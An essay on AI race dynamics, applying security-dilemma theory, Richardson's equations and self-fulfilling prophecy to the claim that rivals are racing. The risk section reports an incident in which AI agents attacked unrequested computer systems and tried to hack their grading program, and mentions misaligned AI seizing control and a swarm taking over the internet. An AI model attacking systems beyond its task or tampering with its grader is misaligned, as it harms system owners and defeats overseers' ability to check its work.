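# Self-fulfilling race beliefs and the security-dilemma spiral in AI development

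## The excuse that a rival is racing

People who build advanced AI quickly, or who want their country to, often justify the speed by saying that a rival company or country will build the same systems anyway, so holding back would only give up the lead. This competitive-pressure excuse is used for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Many who offer it need an excuse because they also believe that such systems could do enormous damage if developers rushed them. But they may have helped create the race they cite. In the spiral model of arms races, which describes how frightened states arm against each other, a government that speeds up out of fear can frighten its rival into speeding up too.

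Two statements from November 2026 show the excuse in use. When an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked President Donald Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he replied that the dangers were manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (9 November 2026). He said he did not mind guardrails but did not want regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do.

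Neither man offers the full excuse, which would combine Amodei's admission of danger with Trump's reluctance to fall behind. Trump plays down the danger, and someone who thinks an act is harmless doesn't need an excuse for it. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he had gone further in September, blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising things that would not happen. Amodei (2026) accepts the danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from the same month. He calls building AI too fast "reckless" and wants the industry to slow down, but he thinks China limits how much it can.

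### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival is racing.
2. It would be a grave harm if the rival won.
3. Restraint on our side would not prevent that harm.
4. So nobody should blame us for imposing the risks of haste.

Racing here means developing AI mainly to get there before a rival, with less caution as a result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it in much the same way, by the goal that drives a developer's decisions. To say that a rival is racing is therefore to make a claim about what the rival wants, which outsiders cannot see directly. A developer might place a large order for chips because it is racing or because it wants to sell more software. Companies have still made the claim with some confidence. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in Abiri (2025), *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned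 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument that a rival's victory would be disastrous. AGI could do most or all human labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up research and economic growth. The resulting economic and technical superiority would lead to military superiority, and finally to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. An authoritarian government with such a lead might make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers,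 or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

So this premise is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, and people who share much of the worry still doubt it. The commentator Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he called the argument for a grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would become military domination. These questions seem fair. Abiri, a law professor, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in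 thirteen months. If leads vanish that fast, coming second is less frightening, but a leader with so small a margin could also lose it by pausing for a few months.

The claim that restraint would not help has a standard form in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. To show how supporters of racing see the choice, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for two parties, of which only the order matters. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each party does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Yet both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

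These payoffs don't support the excuse, though, because a party would race even if its rival held back. "They are racing" only works as a reason for someone who would hold back if the other side did. If the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so that shared restraint beats winning alone, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Anyone who uses the excuse therefore implies that they would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, but some of them say things that are hard to reconcile with that preference. According to Superville and Tang, Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." That would be a reason to race even if the rival held back.

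Restraint is also a matter of degree. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) paraphrased Amodei as saying that the United States can slow down only to the extent that China won't catch up. On that view, a developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on caution without falling behind, and a rival's racing excuses haste only after that lead is used up. A government that claims to be well ahead therefore weakens its own excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the premise more broadly, because a party can influence whether its opponent races.

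### What haste puts at risk

A developer in a hurry has less time to test a system, understand why it behaves as it does and fix the problems it finds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a risk as catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and they list five that a race would make worse. AI systems with goals at odds with human ones might take control. Whoever controls an obedient AGI might use it to seize power. A country that expects to lose the race might start a war to stop the leader before it wins. Rapid disruptions might pile up until societies can no longer cope. Competitive pressure might lead people to hand one decision after another to AI until they could no longer take them back. Amodei describes a smaller case that has already happened, the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems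 that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Defenders of speed have an argument that does not depend on rivals. Safety research may need advanced systems to study and may benefit from their help, so slowing the industry could also slow progress on safety. Amodei thinks this was a good argument in 2023, when studying the models of the day to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks it no longer holds, because current models show enough of the relevant behaviour that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, haste adds to the danger, and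 most of the people at risk belong to neither side of the race.

### Duress and necessity

Even if racing were a developer's best move, the developer might still be to blame for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that racing serves a country's own interest, and they treat whether the country morally ought to race as a separate question. A developer who says "it was our best move, so do not blame us" needs a principle about when pressure excuses harm to other people. Law and moral philosophy have two familiar ones.

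A person can plead duress if they did wrong because someone else's threat left them no reasonable way out. For example, a robber gets into a taxi outside a bank, puts a gun to the driver's head and tells her to drive. She helps him escape, running a red light and nearly hitting a cyclist on the way. A person can plead necessity if they did something that would normally be wrong in order to avoid a greater harm, whatever the source of the danger. For instance, a man might smash the window of a locked car on a hot afternoon because a small child is unconscious inside and nobody else is around.

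The man can offer a justification, which is a claim that his act was permissible, or even required, in those circumstances. The driver would usually offer an excuse. She admits that it was wrong to help a robber and endanger a cyclist, but denies that she is to blame, because a decent person with a gun to her head would have done the same. Philosophers and lawyers argue over particular cases, but they commonly treat necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse.

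Whether an act is justified or only excused affects what other people may do about it. A passer-by may help the man break the window, and the car's owner should not stop him. The police may block the taxi, even though the driver is blameless. Likewise, if competitive pressure justifies racing, outsiders ought to tolerate it, and a legislature that slowed the developers down would be making a mistake. But the legislature may stop the racing if the pressure only excuses it, and the people in danger then have a legitimate complaint.

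Developers and governments tend to conflate necessity and duress. "We must not let an authoritarian state get there first" is a plea of necessity, since it weighs one harm against another. "We have no choice" sounds more like duress. But the robber threatens the driver to make her drive, whereas China has no obvious wish for the United States to race. The danger is what the rival might do with a victory, which makes it more like the heat in the parked car. Unlike the heat, though, a rival responds to what the worried party does, so acting on the worry can increase the danger.

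The danger may also be imaginary. In another version of the taxi case, the man who jumps in with one hand inside his coat and shouts at the driver to go is a customer late for a train. She takes him for an armed robber and runs the red light. Her fear is as real as before, but this is putative duress, because the threat she believes in does not exist. In the original case the man had a gun, so the duress was genuine. Necessity can also be putative, as when the child behind the glass turns out to be a doll. Whether a mistaken belief excuses as much as a true one, and whether it matters how careless the mistake was, are old questions that become harder when acting on the mistake can change the facts.

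### A and B

Two companies, A and B, are each developing advanced AI, and each is willing to go slowly if the other does. A plans eighteen months of safety tests for its next system. B also plans long tests, but it buys an enormous number of chips to serve its existing customers. A's managers learn of the purchase and wrongly conclude that B is trying to develop advanced AI first. A cuts its testing to six months and tells investors and the government that it is in a race it must not lose.

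B's managers read this. They had not planned to hurry, but they now see A hurrying and suppose that it wants to dominate the market, and perhaps more than the market. They cut their tests as well. In the autumn A's managers look at B again, and this time they are right to think that B is racing. When people outside both companies ask why A is exposing them to a system it tested for a third of the planned time, A gives B's racing as the reason.

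Something like this may also happen in real life. Amodei concedes that for a company in Anthropic's position "being ahead also accelerates the field". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said more bluntly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and that this "induces others" to race as well. Neither measured how much Anthropic sped up its competitors. The case also differs from A's in that a company can speed up its competitors without having been mistaken about them.

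A's answer in the autumn is accurate, because B is racing and the harm if B wins may be as bad as A says. A can also say that it honestly believed all this in the spring. But it cannot truthfully say that B was racing then, or that B's racing prompted its own. B can truthfully say both things about A. Other details could strengthen or weaken A's case. B might have sped up by the winter whatever A did, or one telephone call in the spring might have cleared up the confusion about the chips. Criminal law has rules for people who help create the situation they cite in their defence, and those rules do not all lead to the same result. Now that the race is real and the tests are still cut to six months, what defence is A entitled to offer?

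## How fear of a rival's arming produces the arming

A's mistake about B's chips fits a pattern that scholars of international relations have studied since the early Cold War. The political scientist John Herz named it the "security dilemma" in 1950, meaning a situation in which the steps one party takes to make itself safer make another less safe. The English historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament a year later in *History and Human Relations*, and thought it should make historians slower to blame wars on villains.

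Herz and Butterfield explained the security dilemma differently, as Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*. Herz traced it to the situation. Groups that can't count on anyone to protect them must protect themselves, and he summed up their choice as "kill or perish". Butterfield traced it to the limits of what people can know about each other. A government knows that it means no harm, but it cannot feel the fear it causes in others, so it cannot see why they would need to arm against it. The difference matters to anyone who cites a rival's racing as an excuse, because Herz's account allows that a party may understand its rival perfectly well and arm anyway, while Butterfield's implies that it has missed its own part in what the rival does.

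The American political scientist Robert Jervis built both ideas into a theory. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he set out the spiral model, in which parties that want only safety arm in response to each other, and each mistakes the other's fear for hostility. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked why the problem is severe at some times and mild at others. He began with an assurance game and showed that players who all prefer mutual restraint can still arm because none can be sure the others will hold back.

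### The loop

The loop begins with uncertainty about motives. Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why a government can never be sure what another intends. The first is that most weapons can serve attack as well as defence. President George W. Bush's administration said that its planned missile shield would stop a limited attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. Critics replied that a shield could also protect a country that struck first from whatever missiles its victim had left. The second reason is that nobody can see into the minds of another country's leaders, who keep secrets and sometimes lie. Jervis notes that no leader can bind their successors, so even a government that trusts its rival today has to allow for the rival's next leaders.

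A government in this position will often arm as a precaution. Jervis writes that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma think the only drawback is the money spent. He quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a "defensive advantage". If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted some money but not fallen behind. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned that neither side might build. Nicholson also treated a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive.

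A rival sees a country's weapons but not the fear that led the country to build them. Britain had long needed a navy that could protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British naval policy to the Japanese between the world wars, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis does not doubt this, but says the problem was the policy's effect on Japan, whatever the British wanted. A country in Japan's position has reason to build its own ships, which it sees as just as defensive.

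The government that armed first tends to overlook its own part in causing its rival to arm. If it thinks everyone knows that it is peaceful, it will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a nation that was not planning aggression had any cause to fear the treaty that created NATO. Acheson said it had none, and that any nation that complained should remember the biblical saying "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO could only be a sign of guilt.

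Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises the psychology in a lecture note, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Leaders underrate how aggressive their own conduct is. They also believe the other side's behaviour forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. The rival's reaction then looks like unprovoked malice. Flattering national histories make this worse, because citizens who never learned how their country injured others can't see why others would fear it. The belief that one's conduct was forced closely resembles the competitive-pressure excuse. If Van Evera is right, people who sincerely offer that excuse may be showing one of the habits of mind that cause spirals.

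Leaders could try to correct for this by looking at their own actions as a rival would, but Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that they rarely do. They know how hard it is to read other people's intentions but generally think their own are clear. He notes that one would expect every government to have an office for working out how its adversary sees the world. Without that perspective, a government that sees its rival arming takes this as proof of hostility and arms further. The rival then arms in response, which gives the government stronger evidence of danger than it had at the start.

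### Spirals with and without mistakes

Better-informed leaders could not avoid every spiral. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes one kind, which he calls a tragedy, where nobody misperceives anything. A state knows that its measures will threaten others and that they will probably respond, but it sees no other way to be safe.

Van Evera calls the other kinds blunders. Some leaders wrongly believe that threats make other countries give way. When punishing a rival makes it more hostile, they conclude that they did not punish it hard enough. Van Evera counts Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor before and during the First World War, among these leaders. Other leaders misjudge what a rival cares about, often because they do not realise that they are frightening it. During the Korean War in 1950, the United States sent its forces towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border without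 understanding that China considered it vital to keep them away. China then entered the war.

Van Evera suggests that leaders who rely on threats should learn that states resist pressure more often than they yield to it. He also suggests that leaders who overlook the fear they cause should study the rival's point of view and stop making their own country's record look better than it is. Neither remedy would help in a tragic spiral, because everyone in it already understands the situation. A's conduct is closest to the American advance on the Yalu, because A did not see that it was frightening B, although A had also started out with a mistake about the chips. If A had foreseen B's response and cut its tests anyway, it could not credibly have claimed to be surprised when B sped up.

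Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, complained that Jervis had not really explained how well-informed, rational parties could become more and more suspicious of each other. Jervis had noted that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons. Glaser replied that if the weapons are no evidence of motives either way, seeing them should not change a state's opinion of its rival.

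Glaser credits Andrew Kydd with an answer. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models an arms race in which each state is unsure whether the other is greedy (wants more than safety) and how much the other fears it. A hypothetical example shows why the second uncertainty matters. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker, which would rather see mutual restraint than win a race. A greedy A would certainly arm. A security-seeking A would arm only if it feared B, and B, which knows that it is harmless, puts the chance of that at one half. If A arms, B should raise its probability that A is greedy from one half to two thirds (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25)).

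B reasoned correctly. If B had known for certain that a security-seeking A would be afraid, it would have expected A to arm whether or not A was security-seeking, and its estimate would have stayed at one half. Suspicion can therefore grow between parties that reason well, because neither knows how frightened the other is.

Kydd also found that a spiral is not inevitable. Some security seekers can hold back as a costly signal that they mean no harm. The most likely to do so are weak states and states for which racing would be very expensive or war very damaging. His results challenge both psychological accounts in which one side must misread the other and the fatalistic view that security seekers can never recognise each other.

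### Richardson's equations

How much arming a mistaken fear produces depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, expressed this in two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are how heavily A and B are arming, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly A reacts to B's arms and B to A's, while a and b measure how much the expense of its own arms restrains each side. The grievances g and h would lead a side to arm even if the other had no weapons. For the two AI companies, arming can stand for haste, and g for A's mistaken fear about the chips.

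Let a and b be 1, k and l be 0.8, g be 1 and h be 0. B has no grievance and only reacts to A. The levels settle when neither is changing, so x = 0.8y + 1 and y = 0.8x. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.64x + 1. So A settles at 1/0.36, or about 2.78, and B at about 2.22.

If B had ignored A, A's haste would have settled at 1. The other 1.78 is A's reaction to B's haste, and all of B's haste is a reaction to A's. A could truthfully say that nearly two thirds of its haste was a response to B, although neither company would have hurried at all without A's mistake.

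Now suppose that A discovers the mistake and g drops to 0. Both companies gradually go back to where they began. If the unit of time is a year, their combined haste, which had reached 5, halves about every 3.5 years.

If k and l are instead 1.1, each company's reaction to the other outweighs the burden of its own haste, and the race accelerates without limit. (In general, the levels settle if ab is greater than kl and run away if kl is greater than ab.) Starting from zero, A reaches about 3.48 after five units of time and B about 3.01. If A corrects its mistake at that point, the original fear is gone, but the race only slows, because each company's haste is enough to keep the other's growing. After ten units both companies are at about 5.35. Without the correction, A would have been at 8.83 and B at 8.35.

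To turn this race around, A would need goodwill (a negative g), not just the absence of a grievance, and the longer it waited, the more goodwill it would need. If A changed its attitude after five units of time, g would have to be below about −0.65 to bring the combined haste down. After ten units, g would have to be below about −1.72.

Real races run into limits, such as a shortage of money or chips, and leaders can think ahead, although the equations assume they don't. Richardson said he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also keep k and l fixed, but a party that learned its rival was merely frightened might react less strongly. Still, Jervis says Richardson's theory fits well with the years before the First World War, when governments responded sharply to increases in each other's military budgets.

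### Attack, defence and AI

Jervis uses two variables to explain why states react strongly to a rival's arming at some times and not at others. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one. The rival's response is then smaller still, and the race dies down, as it does in Richardson's equations when k and l are low. If attack has the advantage, each side needs a large response and, in a crisis, has a reason to strike first.

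The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. A line of forts protects a country but cannot be used to invade another. Where states can buy this kind of protection, states that only want security can recognise each other, and any state that buys offensive weapons gives warning. One side's land-based nuclear missiles can destroy the other's, so each purchase is alarming. Missiles on submarines are no use against the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes and the other need not respond. Jervis adds that this works only while both sides believe that the ability to retaliate is all they need.

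Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive steps look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

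In AI development, it is hard to tell threatening steps from harmless ones. The same data centre can serve ordinary customers, train a more advanced system or run cyberattacks. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them in someone else's computers. Jervis notes that a new railway or port alarms the neighbours most when it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose could then explain it. AI chips have so much commercial value that a large order for them reveals very little about the buyer's intentions, which is how A came to misread B. Some steps are easier to interpret, such as eighteen months of safety tests, which can't be used to attack a competitor. But outsiders may not be able to check that the tests took place, and safety work might also let a developer release more powerful systems sooner.

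It is harder to say whether attack has the advantage, because that depends on the disputed forecast that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else. If that forecast is right, attack has an extreme advantage, since a country that came second could do nothing to protect itself. If Fearon is right that countermeasures could preserve a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, a country that came second could still protect what matters most and could safely wait for clear evidence before reacting. American officials once had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, supporters of a crash programme thought that "catastrophe becomes all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first, while opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead.

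Leaders can be badly wrong about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and still act on their belief. Before 1914, European governments had watched Prussia win wars quickly and easily under Otto von Bismarck, and they expected the next war to be similar. They spent heavily, reacted sharply to each other and planned to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that Europe could have been in the doubly stable situation in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their technology. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that attack has the advantage. If leaders in Beijing believe this too, both governments will react strongly to each other whether or not it is true.

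Some scholars doubt that Jervis's variables matter in quite the way he supposed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, but as attack gets stronger, their welfare falls and then rises again. Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost always makes them compete. If so, the United States and China would probably have competed over AI even if each could see clearly what the other was doing. Rosato's claim is about great powers, though. Two American companies have a government that could hold both to an agreement, so Herz's problem of having nobody to rely on is much less serious for them.

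### The deterrence model and the naval race

The deterrence model describes conflicts in which one party wants more than safety, unlike the cases so far. A peaceful state makes concessions to an aggressor in the hope of satisfying it. The aggressor concludes that threats work, makes further demands and dismisses later warnings, until it goes too far and starts a war. According to *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992), the model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender and knows that the defender is peaceful. The adversary also sees concessions as weakness and expects a state that gives way on one issue to give way on others.

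This is why a policy that helps under one model does harm under the other. If a government slows its AI programme, a rival that was racing out of fear can slow down too, but a rival that wants to dominate will use the time to get ahead. If the government speeds up instead, it may persuade an ambitious rival that racing is not worthwhile, but it will make a frightened one go faster. Jervis gives the example of British leaders in the 1930s, who applied the spiral model to the wrong adversary. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, they supposed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis says it helped destroy Europe when used with Hitler.

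Van Evera's lecture note offers some guidance on choosing between the models. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. Some aggressors sincerely believe they are victims, and threats may only make them more dangerous. Concessions are riskier if they add to the rival's power to take more later. This seems to favour caution about concessions in AI, because a country that gives up advanced chips or a technical lead may also help its rival build the next system.

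But a rival can be both ambitious and afraid. Glaser calls such states insecure and greedy, and argues that Jervis's two models overlook them. Threats make such a state more afraid, and concessions may give it more opportunities. In *Fear Factor* (2024), a later article about American policy towards China and Russia, Glaser explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the solution is "not so simple" when the state is also insecure.

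The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how hard it can be to decide which model applies. Germany already had a formidable army when it began building a large battle fleet at the end of the nineteenth century, and Britain responded by building more ships. Jervis quotes the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

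Grey's argument supports a deterrence reading. Germany did not need a large fleet to survive, and Jervis agrees that it built its navy as an instrument against Britain. The historian Fritz Fischer documented the expansionist aims of Germany's leaders. Wilhelm II increased suspicion by telling an interviewer that he was building the fleet against the Japanese, a claim Kydd calls preposterous.

The Germans could reply that the Royal Navy could already threaten their trade and colonies in any quarrel, which Jervis says the British often overlooked. Some also feared that it would attack their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked Denmark's at Copenhagen in 1807. The British had exaggerated fears too. In 1909, alarm about how fast Germany might be building led Britain to order eight large warships in one year.

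Either an aggressor or a frightened state might have built that fleet, so the ships alone are not enough to establish Germany's motives. Glaser points out that even proof that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked the war in 1914 would not discredit the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity was not what made Germany want the war. But proof that Germany was insecure would not show that British restraint would have satisfied it. Germany looks most like Glaser's mixed case. Arguments about AI have the same gap in evidence, since proof that China has ambitions would not show that it would have raced without American provocation.

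### Experiments in China and the United States

People facing a rival seem to lean towards the deterrence model when they don't have time to think. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer put people under time pressure in one study and surveyed their thinking styles in another. They also analysed a large body of text from American Cold War foreign-policy leaders and examined Ronald Reagan's presidency. Across the four studies, they found that intuition favoured retaliation and standing firm, while careful analysis tended towards diplomacy.

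Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested the loop more directly, with paired survey experiments on how the Chinese and American publics thought about each other. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking, which was especially strong among the Chinese respondents.

They also tested whether it would help to get people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation, which counts against empathy as a remedy for Butterfield's problem. A possible explanation is that understanding a rival's point of view doesn't always reassure people. If A's managers realise that B is afraid of them, they also learn that B has a reason to speed up. And if they already believe that B is hostile, they may imagine that B's thoughts are hostile too.

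Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about officials and analysts in a monograph on competition between the United States and China. She thinks perspective-taking is necessary but can amplify a conflict, because American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China and Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary.

These experiments tested members of the public, who do not decide how fast a country or a company develops AI. That limits what the experiments can show, but perhaps less than one might expect. Kertzer (2022) reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. Deciding in a committee does not seem to help much either, since Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) found in three large experiments that groups were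 just as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish.

Explaining the security dilemma to people may not free them from it either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider things that ought to make a rival less alarming, including the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' economic ties and the existence of nuclear weapons. They also prompted some to consider that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced how threatened people felt. Telling A's managers in the autumn that B was probably just reacting to them might therefore not have persuaded them to slow down, even if it was true.

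## When a belief about a rival makes itself true

In the spring A's managers believed something false about B, and by acting on it they had made it true by the autumn. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms others, who join it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

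Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes "the originally false conception come true". He thought such beliefs were hard to dislodge, because someone who spreads a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can point to the bank's later failure as proof of having been right. He also mentioned an arms race, in which two nations that think war is inevitable prepare for it and so help bring it about.

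A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. Merton called such a prediction a suicidal prophecy. If A's talk of a race had alarmed the government into requiring both companies to do eighteen months of tests, there would have been no race.

A's belief was false, because B had planned long tests. But real companies often haven't decided how fast to go, so a belief about their plans may be neither true nor false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) discusses a similar problem, in which police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, but easier to ask whether it would have gone home if the police had shown restraint. If it would have, Biggs calls the police's belief about the crowd arbitrary, because a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

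Biggs also requires that someone involved mistakenly assume the belief merely reflected the facts, so A's belief would not count if everyone at both companies realised that A had frightened B into racing. But the race would have started in the same way, so this condition has more to do with what A can honestly say than with what made B speed up.

### Did the belief make the difference?

When A says in the autumn that B is racing, there are four possible histories behind the complaint:

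| What happened | Would B have raced if A had not believed it was racing? | Is B racing in the autumn? |
|---|---|---|
| A's belief caused the race | No | Yes |
| A's belief only sped the race up | Yes, but later or with less haste | Yes |
| B would have raced anyway | Yes, just as soon and just as hard | Yes |
| A's belief stayed false | No | No, but A thinks it is |

In the story so far, A's belief caused the race. But suppose B's investors were about to demand faster releases, and B would have cut its tests by the winter whatever A did. Then A's belief only made the race start sooner. Or suppose B had secretly decided in January to cut its tests to a few months. A would still have misread the chip order, but its conclusion would have been right by luck and changed nothing.

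B might also never race. It might respond to A's haste by asking regulators to investigate A and by keeping its own research more secret. A's managers could easily take the complaint as an attempt to slow them down and the secrecy as a sign that B had something to hide. They would become more certain that B was racing, even though B was still running its long tests. Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the belief has to become true. If it only seems to, the believer is interpreting new evidence to fit an old opinion.

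Biggs proposes a counterfactual test to tell these histories apart. We ask what B would have done if, in the spring, A had believed B was going slowly and everything else had been the same.

The test changes what A believed, not what A did. If A would have cut its testing anyway to please its own investors, A's haste may have caused B's, but A's belief did not. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main application of the idea, racial discrimination. Merton argued that white Americans thought Black Americans were less intelligent, gave them worse schools and then treated the results as evidence. Biggs asks whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if they had changed their minds about intelligence. He suspects the belief was mostly a rationalisation of hatred and fear. The same suspicion applies to a company that says it hurried out of fear but expected to make a lot of money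 by hurrying.

It is hard for the people involved to tell whether A's belief caused the race or correctly described one already under way, because the same events follow in both cases, and nobody can run the year again with a better-informed A. In some fields, researchers can test by experiment whether a belief makes itself true. Experimenters have picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils were especially promising. Biggs reports that, under the most favourable conditions, those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the others.

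Merton described white trade unionists who excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Black workers who could not join a union or get most other jobs often had little choice but to take the work employers offered during strikes. In industries where the unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking almost disappeared.

Economic historians have also tested Merton's bank story by checking whether the banks that failed in a panic already looked weak in their earlier accounts. Biggs finds clear evidence that runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed differed beforehand from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the sound ones. Teachers' expectations are also mostly accurate.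 So although a belief can make itself true, events that bear it out don't prove that it did.

The equivalent of a bank's earlier accounts would be B's budgets and testing plans from before it heard that A had sped up. But companies and governments keep such plans secret, and they may not have made any. Anything B did later is weak evidence, because B would be racing by then in three of the four histories. Richardson's equations would settle the question if anyone knew how strongly each company reacts to the other, but nobody does. The answer also depends on the time frame, because a competitor that would not have raced this year might well have raced within ten years.

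### When fear can change what a party does

A belief about a rival can cause a race only if it affects what the believer does, and that depends on the payoffs. Take an assurance game in which each party gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the probability that the rival races. Then

racing is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

holding back is worth 0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p

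Racing is better for A when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which happens when p is above one third. If a rumour raises A's estimate from 10 to 30 percent, A still holds back, but if it raises the estimate from 30 to 40 percent, A races. A further rise to 90 percent doesn't change A's choice, because A is already racing.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, A should race once it thinks the chance that B will race is more than one in thirteen. Biggs explains bank runs in much the same way. Withdrawing your savings from a sound bank is a small nuisance, but you could lose everything by leaving them in a failing one, so it makes sense to act on a doubtful rumour. When people exaggerate what a rival could do with a victory, they therefore make it easier for weak evidence of racing to start a race.

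If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other original payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5 − 3p and holding back is still worth 4 − 4p. Racing is then better by 1 + p, which is positive for every value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A races whatever it believes about B's plans.

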